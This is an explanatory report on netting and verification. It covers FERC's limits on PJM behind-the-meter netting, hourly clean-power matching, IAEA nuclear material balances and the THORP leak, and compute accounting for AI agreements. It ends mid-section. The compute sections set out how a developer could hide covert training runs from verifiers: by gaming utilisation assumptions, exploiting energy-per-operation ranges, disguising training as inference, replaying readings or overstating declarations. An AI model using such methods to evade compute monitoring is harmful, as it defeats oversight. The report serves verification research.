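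A data centre can depend on the grid even when its net draw is zero. Its demand varies from moment to moment, and if the generator beside it can't match those changes exactly, power stations elsewhere make up the difference. This is called regulation service, and it keeps the grid's frequency at 60 hertz. Another service, black start, uses generators that can start without outside power to help restore the grid after a blackout. FERC found that data centres connected in this way benefit from black start "even if they have zero net energy withdrawals". It therefore ordered customers taking its new transmission services for such sites to pay for both services on their gross demand, which would be the full 1,000 MW in the example.

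### What FERC changed

On 18 December 2025, FERC found that PJM's netting rules no longer met the "just and reasonable" legal standard for electricity rates. It told PJM to limit how much load a customer could net at one electrical location. Stanisz's slides list possible limits of 10, 20, 50 and 200 MW, and PJM proposed 50 MW in February 2026.

FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on 18 June, accepted the 50 MW limit but changed what it applied to. PJM had wanted to apply it to the generator's rated capacity and bar customers over the limit from netting at all. FERC objected that a customer with 50 MW of load behind its own generator could then net all of it, while a customer with 50.1 MW could net none, though the two posed virtually the same risk to the grid. Under FERC's version, both can net 50 MW, so their net loads are 0 and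 0.1 MW.

The example data centre can therefore subtract 50 MW instead of 900, and counts as 950 MW if it keeps PJM's standard transmission service. It can't net at all under that service if it connects on the power plant's side of the grid connection, an arrangement FERC calls co-located load. But FERC also told PJM to create services for customers willing to limit how much power they draw.

| Arrangement for the 1,000 MW site | Demand PJM charges for | What the site may draw |
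|---|---|---|
| Netting under the 2004 rules | 100 MW | 1,000 MW if the generator fails |
| Standard service with the new limit on netting | 950 MW | 1,000 MW at any time |
| Standard service for co-located load | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW at any time |
| Firm contract demand, set at 100 MW | 100 MW | Never more than 100 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand | The amount reserved, which can be zero | That amount, when the grid has room |

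A data centre that chooses the fourth arrangement pays for the same 100 MW of transmission as before, but it must install equipment that limits its draw to that level. If the generator fails, the data centre has to shut down most of its chips or find other power on site. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes how PJM would enforce the limit. If the customer exceeds its reservation in even one five-minute interval, it pays a penalty for that hour at twice the normal rate, and the penalty grows with repeated violations. A second failure to follow PJM's instructions ends the service.

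This rule limits the net flow. PJM promises to deliver 100 MW, and the meter at the boundary shows whether the customer took more, so PJM can enforce the limit without relying on the customer's account of how the generator was running.

Companies objected to the 50 MW limit for different reasons. Constellation, a power company, said it was too high, and unfair to co-located data centres, which couldn't net anything. Industrial customers and the railway company Amtrak wanted at least 200 MW. Amtrak generates more than 50 MW of its own power at 25 hertz, an unusual frequency that its trains need on part of the Northeast Corridor. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, wanted the limit to grow with the size of the load. FERC thought 50 MW was a reasonable balance, because a higher limit would leave more demand that PJM had to serve but hadn't planned for.

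EDF power solutions, an energy developer, pointed out that companies might build several small sites close together to stay under the limit. In principle, twenty neighbouring 50 MW sites, each with its own generator, could have a total demand of 1,000 MW that was counted as zero. FERC acknowledged the concern but kept the limit. It also rejected the company's alternative of charging large customers for transmission on their gross demand but for generating capacity on their net demand. This alternative would not have solved the shortage of reserves.

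### Who can go on netting

Customers that were already netting may continue under the old rules until 18 December 2028. If a netting arrangement depends on a contract that was in force on 18 December 2025, the customer may continue until the contract ends, including any renewals it allows. FERC said construction contracts might qualify, so some generators that weren't yet running on that date could still be exempt from the 50 MW limit. Backup generators that run only when the grid is in trouble don't count towards the limit.

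Municipal utilities and electric cooperatives have a separate netting scheme, with a cap of 3,000 MW across the whole region. FERC left it alone.

FERC also ordered an exemption for some cogeneration plants, which produce both electricity and useful heat. The chemical company Eastman has 194 MW of generation at its factory in Kingsport, Tennessee, and uses steam from the same plant in its manufacturing. If the plant stops, the factory loses its steam and much of its demand for electricity. To qualify for the exemption, a customer must show that its load falls when its generator trips.

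PJM had asked for a broader exemption covering every existing plant with a particular status under a 1978 energy law. FERC refused, because the grid may have to replace just as much power when an efficient generator fails as when any other does. Suppose an ordinary site and a factory that relies on steam from its generator each use 200 MW and generate 190 MW, so both draw 10 MW from the grid. If the generators fail, the ordinary site needs 200 MW from the grid, while the factory may need very little because it can't run without the steam. The net reading is therefore a reliable guide to what the grid might have to supply for the factory, but not for the ordinary site.

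### The argument from "actual use"

The industrial customers argued that FERC had abandoned the principle, which it had upheld in decisions since 2003, that customers should pay for transmission according to their actual use of the system. They said a company that generates 900 MW of its own power and takes 100 MW from the grid should pay for 100 MW of transmission, because that is what it uses.

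They also called the change discriminatory. Suppose two factories each draw 100 MW from the grid during the peak, one by shutting down 900 MW of machinery and the other by running its machinery on a 900 MW generator. Under the new rule, the first would pay for 100 MW and the second for 950 MW. The customers said they were willing to discuss standby fees but objected to charges that ignored actual use altogether.

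FERC replied that it had found only that netting by very large loads now shifted costs onto other customers and put reliability at risk, and that it had not rejected actual use as a basis for charges everywhere. A customer on the standard service has the right to draw its full demand at any time, so a charge on gross demand roughly matches the service it receives. FERC saw no discrimination, because customers with and without generators would all pay on gross load, apart from the 50 MW allowance, and all could save money by reducing that load.

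The reply doesn't fully answer the comparison between the two factories, since the first can also return to full demand the next day. But the first factory's operator chooses when to restart, while a generator can fail during the peak, when the grid is least able to supply the extra power. FERC also let customers with their own generators use the new contract services, so they can pay for less. A company that says it needs only 100 MW can buy 100 MW if it accepts equipment that stops it from taking more.

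### Orders and filings during 2026

PJM has been revising its rules in stages. FERC's *Order on Compliance and Directing Further Compliance* (16 April 2026) dealt with the first filing, which covered how generators that serve co-located loads connect to the grid. Wilson and colleagues report that FERC accepted the filing only in part. The June order required further filings by 17 August, including the corrected netting rule. The National Law Review noted that courts could now review the December order, as modified in June.

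PJM proposed to start the new contract services on 1 June 2029, more than five months after the transition period for netting ends. If both dates stood, a large customer without a qualifying contract would lose netting before it could buy the new services. FERC told PJM to justify the start date and to say whether any of the services could start sooner.

In October, FERC rejected most of another PJM plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had wanted to curtail large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The objections Howland reports concern curtailment, not the limit on netting.

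In June, FERC had also ordered all six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM, to defend or reform how they connect large loads. The orders covered charges for data centres with their own generation. The main operators filed their proposals on 16 November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study new loads and new generators together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

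### Matching a year's electricity with a year's solar power

AI companies also net electricity over time. A company adds up what its data centres used in a year and buys certificates for the same amount of clean power, usually one for each megawatt-hour (MWh) that a wind or solar farm generated. It can then claim to have matched all its consumption, even if the farm generated power at noon and the data centre used power at midnight.

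Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW. It uses 2,400 MWh a day, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 8,760 hours of a year. The company contracts with a solar farm that generates the same amount. For simplicity, suppose every day is alike, with output climbing from zero at 6 am to 314 MW at noon and falling back to zero at 6 pm along a smooth curve.

The farm covers the data centre's full 100 MW during ten of the twelve daylight hours. It generates about 41 MWh in each of the first and last hours. Counted hour by hour, it covers 1,082 of the 2,400 MWh that the data centre uses each day, or 45%. The rest of its output is midday surplus that the data centre can't use.

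| Netting period | Matched | Still needed from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 876 GWh | 0 |
| One hour | 395 GWh | 481 GWh |

If gas plants supply the missing 481 GWh and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, they emit about 192,000 tonnes a year to power the data centre, even though its annual net figure is zero. A real solar farm would leave a larger shortfall, because it generates less in winter and on cloudy days. In this simplified case, ignoring losses, a battery that could move about 1,320 MWh from day to night would cover the shortfall.

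Google publishes both annual and hourly figures. It has matched its annual electricity consumption with renewable purchases since 2017, but clean power covered 66% of its consumption in 2024 when counted by the hour on the grids where it operates. In *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2024) modelled US electricity and found that annual matching did little to reduce long-run emissions, while hourly matching reduced them more but cost more. In *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement*, Riepin and Brown (2024) modelled European buyers and found that they could match 90% to 95% of their consumption by the hour for slightly more than the cost of annual matching, but that the last few per cent were much more expensive.

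The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards most large companies use to report emissions, is revising its rules on purchased electricity, known as Scope 2. The draft it released for consultation in October 2025 would require companies claiming clean power to match it with their consumption in the same hour, and to buy it from a region that could deliver it to them. Smaller companies could be exempt. The organisation planned to publish the final standard in 2027.

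A verifier would learn little about computing from either version if the company published only the shortfall. A 1,000 MW data centre with ten times as many certificates would have the same annual shortfall of zero as the 100 MW one. Hourly figures could reveal much more, but only when the company's power sources happen to produce nothing. A solar farm produces nothing at midnight, so the midnight shortfall of a data centre that relies on solar alone is its entire consumption. If the company added wind power or a battery, the shortfall would shrink and no longer show the size of the site.

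Companies that follow the existing standard already disclose more than the net figure, because they must also report an emissions total that ignores certificates. With grid power at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the 100 MW site would report about 350,000 tonnes in that total. Anyone who knew the grid's emissions rate could divide by it to recover the 876 GWh. However, most companies report one total for many sites, so an outsider usually couldn't work out the figure for a single data centre from it.

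### What a verifier would lose

The power a site uses puts a rough upper limit on how much computing it can do. An inspector who took the example data centre's grid reading of 100 MW as its total demand would set that limit ten times too low. If the inspector knew that the site had a 900 MW generator but not when it ran, they could only conclude that demand was between 100 and 1,000 MW. They would need a separate reading from the generator to narrow that range.

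FERC's dispute with the industrial customers concerned a similar distinction. The customers wanted to pay for the power that passed through the grid connection, but FERC worried about demand behind the generator that could reach the grid at any moment. A verifier of AI agreements would have to account for this demand even if it never reached the grid, because chips running on local power can train a model just as well.

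People living near Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, faced this problem in practice. xAI brought in gas turbines to run the site while it waited for a larger grid connection, and applied for a permit covering 15 of them. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had the site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The city's mayor had said only 15 were switched on, but thermal images showed at least 33 giving off heat.

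The grid supply first approved for the site was 150 MW, so a meter on that connection would never have read above 150 MW, however many turbines were running. The flight didn't measure consumption either, because a hot turbine may be running at half power, but it showed that the site had far more power available than the grid connection or the permit application suggested.

Several measures proposed or ordered during 2026 would put more of this information on record. FERC told PJM to require metering and live data from customers that use the new transmission services, to monitor how much they drew, and asked for an annual report on those services. According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*, PJM separately proposed a registry of every customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. The registry would count a site's grid connections within a one-mile radius together,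 making it harder to hide a large site by splitting it into small ones. Its future is in doubt because it was part of PJM's wider plan for large loads, most of which FERC rejected in October.

Even a complete registry of peak demand would not show how much electricity a site used over a quarter, or where it came from. For that, a verifier would need the consumption broken down by source:

consumption = grid imports − exports + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

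Suppose that for one hour the example site imports 100 MW, generates 900 MW, draws 50 MW from its battery and exports nothing. It uses 1,050 MWh, and leaving out any of these sources would make the total too low. The total should also include backup generators, although FERC leaves them out of its 50 MW limit. A developer might object that hourly figures would reveal its training schedule, so the verifier might have to accept daily or weekly totals for each source. Those would still show the site's gross consumption, because they don't subtract local generation.

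Some data centres may soon have no grid reading. Under FERC's December order, a power plant owner who doesn't want to arrange transmission service for the data centre beside the plant can disconnect the plant from PJM and supply the data centre in isolation. PJM would then not need to plan for the site, and its records would correctly show no demand there. A verifier would have to find the data centre some other way, perhaps from its fuel deliveries or the heat of its turbines, and then meter the generators directly.

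## Verifying by balance in nuclear safeguards and compute accounting

An inspector can verify something by subtracting one total from another if the inspector has measured both. Nuclear inspectors have long checked plants this way, comparing how much plutonium or uranium a plant should hold with how much it does hold. Compute accounting would apply the same idea to AI chips.

### Material unaccounted for

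The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, publishes a glossary of its inspection methods. The 2022 edition defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the stock that a plant's records imply and the stock that somebody has measured:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. Its records imply a closing stock of 600 kg. If the staff measure 592 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg.

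Whether 8 kg is a bad sign depends on the plant. If the material comes in countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other value points to a mistake or diversion. A plant that handles solutions and powders will almost never get exactly zero, because some material clings to the equipment and measurements are imperfect. The MUF can even be negative, which makes it look as if the plant has gained plutonium.

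The method requires three conditions. The first is that the material is conserved, so that a missing kilogram must have gone somewhere. Plutonium meets this condition almost perfectly, since it decays at a known rate and accountants can record the loss. Computer files don't meet it at all, because anyone can copy them.

Someone also has to measure every gross flow. If the plant secretly received 8 kg and sent 8 kg to a weapons programme, neither movement would appear in the records and the MUF would not change.

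Finally, the inspector has to know how large the measurement errors are. The IAEA combines the errors in all four terms of the equation into one standard deviation for the balance. It traditionally treats a MUF as significant only if it is at least two or three standard deviations from zero. A MUF of 8 kg would be alarming if the standard deviation were 1 kg and unremarkable if it were 80 kg.

### What an 80 kg error can hide

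The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with an error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the errors follow a bell curve, and the inspector accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, the alarm has to be set at a MUF of about 186 kg. The chance of catching a real loss depends on its size.

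| Plutonium missing | Chance that the annual balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 8 kg | 1.3% |
| 80 kg | 9% |
| 160 kg | 37% |
| 289 kg | 90% |

A thief who took one significant quantity would hardly be more likely to set off the alarm than an honest operator. To catch a loss of 8 kg nine times out of ten, the plant would need a standard deviation of about 2.2 kg, or 0.03% of what it handles. The IAEA's glossary calls hiding a theft inside this uncertainty "diversion into MUF", and the thief can do it without falsifying any records.

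An annual balance may also come too late. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden loss:

- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is not in irradiated material;
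- three months for the same materials in irradiated form, such as spent fuel;
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation before anyone could use it in a weapon.

States about which the agency has reached a broader favourable conclusion may get longer.

Monthly balances make sudden losses easier to detect. About 667 kg passes through the example plant in a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock. The chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg in one month rises to about 13%. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest operator has about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

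A theft of two-thirds of a kilogram a month would be too small to distinguish from the error in any one month's result. The inspector can add up the monthly results. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year is 23 kg. If they all come from one badly calibrated scale, they add up to 80 kg again, because repeating a measurement reduces random error but not a constant bias.

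The IAEA treats accounting as the most important safeguard, but for these reasons it also uses seals and cameras, which can show that somebody opened a container even if the missing amount is too small to measure.

### The leak at THORP

In 2005, a material balance helped reveal a large loss at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England. The plant dissolved spent nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium. The solution then went to one of two accountancy tanks, where staff weighed it and took samples.

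Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006), a review by consulting engineers that draws on the operator's inquiry, traces the leak to a cracked feed pipe. Each tank hung from four steel rods attached to a weighing device. The tanks moved as machinery stirred and emptied them, and over the years this movement cracked the pipe. The solution ran down the outside of one tank and onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell that nobody could enter.

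The leak may have started in July 2004, and the pipe broke badly around 15 January 2005, according to a US Department of Energy safety bulletin. A remote camera found the liquid on 20 April. By then about 83 cubic metres had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and around 160 kg of plutonium, according to the UK regulator's findings as reported in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. That is 20 significant quantities of plutonium. The Greenpeace review gives 84 cubic metres and 19 tonnes of uranium. None of the liquid left the cell, and nobody was hurt, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*.

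The plant's accounts for a batch of fuel processed between September 2004 and late January 2005 were 3% short. An independent check confirmed the shortfall, and further checks raised the estimate to 3.9% and then 9%. Other warnings had failed. Staff tried ten times between June 2003 and April 2005 to take samples from the sump under the tanks. The sampling equipment may have been faulty, and the laboratory seems to have taken an empty sample pot to mean an empty sump. The US bulletin mentions that rapid rises in the sump's level and the cell's temperature were also recorded.

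The balance revealed a loss that the sump samples had missed, but slowly. Staff often finished the safeguards paperwork after a batch had gone through the plant, sometimes months after. Greenpeace International's review adds that senior managers kept the plant running even after the evidence of a leak was compelling. The leak lasted up to nine months, whereas the IAEA's goal is three months, which is the closest comparison because the solution still contained the fuel's fission products.

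The accounts also couldn't show where the material was. A 9% shortfall could have meant a leak, a theft or a measurement error, and it took a camera to find out which.

### False records can balance perfectly

The records at THORP revealed the loss, but a dishonest operator could falsify records to hide one. In the earlier example, the staff measured 592 kg when the records implied 600 kg. If someone had stolen the missing 8 kg, the operator could report a closing stock of 600 kg, making the MUF zero. It could also claim to have sent an extra 8 kg to waste, which would lower the expected stock to 592 kg and again make the MUF zero. The IAEA calls unverified entries of this second kind "MUF tuners".

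A MUF of zero is therefore worth little on its own. If the operator has falsified the closing stock, the only way to find out is to measure the containers and compare the results with the declaration. The IAEA measures a random sample, with a size given by

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, D is the number that the operator would have to empty to obtain the amount in question, and β is the chance of missing them all. Suppose there are 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. Stealing 8 kg means emptying four. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, the inspector has to measure 88 containers. For a 20% chance, 11 are enough. (The 2001 glossary gives 90% and 20% as the agency's "high" and "low" levels.)

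If the thief instead took only 40 grams from every container, every container in a sample would be short. The inspector could then weigh fewer containers but would need a much more accurate scale.

### Chip-hours as the material

Compute accounting works the same way. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of what its chips did, just as a nuclear plant keeps records, and that the verifier check the register.

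Chip-hours satisfy the conservation condition because each chip supplies exactly 24 a day, whether it is busy or idle, and no developer can create more without adding chips. But they leave no closing stock that an inspector could measure again later, as one can reweigh a plant's plutonium. The verifier therefore has to record chip-hours as they happen or rely on the developer's own logs.

The total depends on knowing how many chips there are. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares this to the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. The AI version would be a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand such lists, and none exists.

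Baker and colleagues suggest counting the hours with electricity meters on the power supply to each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and generators supplying unmetered power. The developer could inspect a random sample of the meters for unauthorised functions, and the verifier would read the meters only on site and under supervision.

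It is harder to work out how much of the total the declared jobs account for. Baker and colleagues give three ways to do it.

| Option | Total to explain | Part that declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A. Chip-hours | Chip-hours in active use | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) |
| B. Operations | Operations estimated from power or other measurements | Declared operations × (operations executed ÷ operations required) |
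| C. Signatures | Chip-hours in active use | Chip-hours whose physical signature matches the declared work |

In all three cases, the verifier subtracts the last column from the middle one and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run.

### How utilisation changes the remainder

Option A depends on utilisation, which, according to Baker and colleagues, ranges from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's peak speed, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the quality of the software. Training commonly reaches about 50%.

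This is difficult partly because chips often do the same calculation twice. Training a model involves working backwards through intermediate results, and it can be quicker to recalculate these than to fetch them from memory. Suppose a run requires 10²⁶ operations and the chips repeat 30% of them, so they execute 1.3 × 10²⁶. If the chips run at 52% of peak speed counting every operation, their utilisation is 40% counting each operation once. Option A uses the 40% figure because the declared total includes only the operations that the model requires.

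The earlier cluster of 50,000 chips supplies 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the developer declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations, the run accounts for about 69 million of those chip-hours at the 40% utilisation used before, but only about 56 million at 50%.

| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Explained (million chip-hours) | Unexplained (million chip-hours) | Largest hidden run at that utilisation |
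|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93 | 15 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 69 | 39 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 56 | 52 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ |

In every row, the developer declared the same run and the chips were on for the same time. Only the verifier's assumption differs, and raising it from 30% to 50% makes the largest possible hidden run more than five times bigger.

If the verifier assumes lower chip utilization than the developer achieves, the developer can hide a run. For example, if the verifier assumes 40% and the developer achieves 50%, the declared run takes 56 million chip-hours, but the verifier expects it to take 69 million. The developer can use the other 14 million for a secret run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the EU threshold, and the accounts will still balance.

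If the assumption is too high, the same 14 million chip-hours cause a false alarm. An honest developer that achieves 40% uses 69 million chip-hours, but a verifier who assumes 50% can account for only 56 million of them.

Baker and colleagues would have the verifier err on the high side, so that a developer can't gain hidden compute by being unexpectedly efficient. That makes honest developers look suspicious unless the estimate is close. Suppose a developer spends all 108 million chip-hours on declared training. The share that appears unexplained is

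1 − (actual utilisation ÷ assumed utilisation)

To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the verifier has to match about 94% of this cluster's time to declared work, as before. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the developer's real utilisation would have to be at least 37.4%. Few engineers could promise to keep utilisation within three percentage points of a target for a whole quarter, through hardware faults and software changes.

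Work for customers is harder still to account for. Suppose the developer uses the 39 million chip-hours left after its training run to answer customers' questions, at 10% utilisation. If the verifier thinks 20% is achievable, it will accept that this work accounts for only half of those chip-hours. The other 19 million would be enough for a training run of 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, twice as many operations as the customers' work required.

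Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what similar clusters have achieved and helping developers reach it, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that such help would mean giving technology to a rival, though they think the possible efficiency gains are limited. If a developer discovered a faster method, its chips' power use might also change in a way that Option C would detect.

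### Estimating operations from power

Option B avoids guessing how efficient the developer is, at least in principle. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier could measure the chips' power and convert it into operations:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P(t) is the power in watts at each moment, and e(t) is the number of operations the chips perform per joule. The verifier then compares the total with the declared operations, after allowing for repeated ones. Without this allowance, the run in the example would account for only 10²⁶ of the 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations the chips executed, and an honest developer would seem to be hiding 3 × 10²⁵. Banning repetition would remove this discrepancy but make training much less efficient. Answering customers' questions doesn't normally involve repetition, so Option B suits that work better.

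The weak point is e(t), because the developer controls it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much it can vary on Nvidia's A100 chip. The operation that used the most energy in their tests took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the one that used the least took 0.786, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, because calculating with short, rough numbers takes less energy than calculating with long, precise ones. The values matter too, since multiplying by zero takes less energy than multiplying two arbitrary numbers. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

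A cheat can exploit this range by doing the declared work cheaply and spending the spare energy on something else. The most it can hide is

hidden operations = [(a − b) × D + w] ÷ c

Here D is the number of declared operations, a and b are the most and least energy each one could plausibly use, w is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses when it isn't calculating, and c is the least energy a hidden operation uses.

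A developer might declare that one A100 performed 131 trillion 16-bit operations in one second, which is 42% of what the chip can do in that format. An honest run could use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules for these operations, so a developer who used only 144 could hide another 143. Uncertainty about the chip's overhead could hide about 41 more. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 joules is enough for about 361 trillion of them. The chip could fit them into the remaining 58% of the second because it runs twice as fast in 8-bit format.

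The hidden work is then 1.16 times what the chip could have done in one second of 16-bit operations. This worst case assumes that every quantity favours the cheat at once, and the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. When the researchers ran a real version of the trick, the cheating run used the same total energy as an honest run and hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Power alone is therefore a weak check, even if the meter is perfect and the declared work really took place.

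The verifier can lower the limit with more information.

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Most that a cheat could hide, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared format | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from running it again on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a realistic piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

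Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. Lowering the limit to 0.34 also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet provide. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the limit stays near 1 without this information.

They tested single chips of one model and don't claim that the results apply to a whole data centre. Even if the results did apply, 0.059 would be a large fraction. At peak speed, the example cluster could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is 2.3 × 10²⁵, more than twice the EU threshold.

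### Recognising work by its power signature

In Option C, the verifier looks for patterns in the power or other signals that show what kind of work the chips are doing, instead of counting operations. Several groups tested this in 2026, and their results are much better than those for total power.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw dips briefly at the end of each step, when the model's weights are updated.

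They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they used a detection program that had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to a few weights with long stretches of inference, and the program caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A further test specifically for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

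An external sensor has an advantage over the chip's own readings, which reach the verifier through software that the developer controls. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such readings to detect hidden training with about 98% accuracy, but detection fell to about 43% for the hardest disguise. The developer might not need a disguise, since it could use its control of the software to replay old readings.

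These programs learn from examples of training. The program in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead learned only from examples of the declared work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged everything else. This approach is closer to Option C. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

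One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of the 50,000 chips in the example raised one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 12 million in 90 days. The verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before investigating anything. The example also includes a declared training run, and Kimpson's test didn't try to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

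The program also has to learn from recordings that contain only declared work. It used 340 windows of declared work to set how unusual a signal must be to count as suspicious. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds in total), the program stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Deliberately running some training to test the alarm can expose some faults of this kind, but it would not have exposed this one, because the program still caught ordinary training.

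Sensors on every chip would be expensive, so a meter for the whole building is an attractive alternative. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

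A developer could hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The best disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. All the power data was simulated. The method detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

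### Declarations have to be checked too

Better sensors improve the verifier's estimate of what the chips did, but every option also depends on the developer's declaration. A developer can overstate its work, much as a plant can overstate its waste. Suppose it declares 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for a run that really took 10²⁶. At 40% utilisation, the declared run would account for 104 million of the 108 million chip-hours, leaving only 4 million unexplained. But the real run left 39 million free, and the developer could have used 35 million of them for a secret run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

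To catch this, the verifier has to confirm the figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations separately. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating the number from the model, data and code, or rerunning parts of the job and counting the operations. Both methods require access to what the developer most wants to protect, although the checks could run on equipment that keeps it confidential.

A remainder of 4 million is good evidence if somebody has checked both the 108 million and the 104 million, just as zero material unaccounted for (MUF) is good evidence if somebody has weighed the plutonium. If nobody has checked the two compute figures, the developer can report any remainder it likes.

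## How to prove a limit was kept while the gross figures stay secret

A balance is only as reliable as the gross totals used to calculate it, but a developer may not want a rival government to see those totals. Netting keeps them secret by discarding them. A developer could instead keep the totals, lock them so it can't change them later, and prove one agreed statement about them without revealing them, such as that it rented no more than 10 million chip-hours in the quarter.

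### Locking a number

A commitment is a value that fixes a number without revealing it, rather like a sealed envelope that the developer hands over in advance. The kind that suits metering best is the Pedersen commitment:

C = gᵐ × hʳ (mod p)

Here m is the number to protect, r is a random number the developer keeps secret, and p is a very large prime. "Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Everyone knows g, h and p. Eccles and Halak (2017), in *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering*, use a p of at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 decimal digits.

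The verifier learns nothing about m from C, because for every other number there is some r that would have produced the same C. In practice, the developer can't find that r, so it can't later claim to have committed to a different number. Finding it would require working out which power of g equals h, and no known method can do that on an ordinary computer with numbers this large. A big enough quantum computer could, so a treaty meant to last for decades might need another scheme. To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

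A toy version with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3 shows the arithmetic, although numbers this small protect nothing. In the opening case, the developer rented 7 million chip-hours in and 1 million out. Counting in millions, it picks r = 4 for the inflow and r = 1 for the outflow:

A = 2⁷ × 3⁴ = 10,368, which leaves 18

B = 2¹ × 3¹ = 6

The verifier receives only the commitments 18 and 6. Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents, so multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum. 18 × 6 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16, the commitment to 8 with r = 5. Dividing gives a commitment to the difference: 18 ÷ 6 = 3, the commitment to 6 with r = 3.

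If the developer reveals a net figure of 6 and an r of 3, the verifier can calculate 2⁶ × 3³ = 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 3, and see that it matches. The verifier now knows the net figure and that it follows from the two locked gross figures, but hasn't learned either gross figure.

### Proving that a total is below a limit

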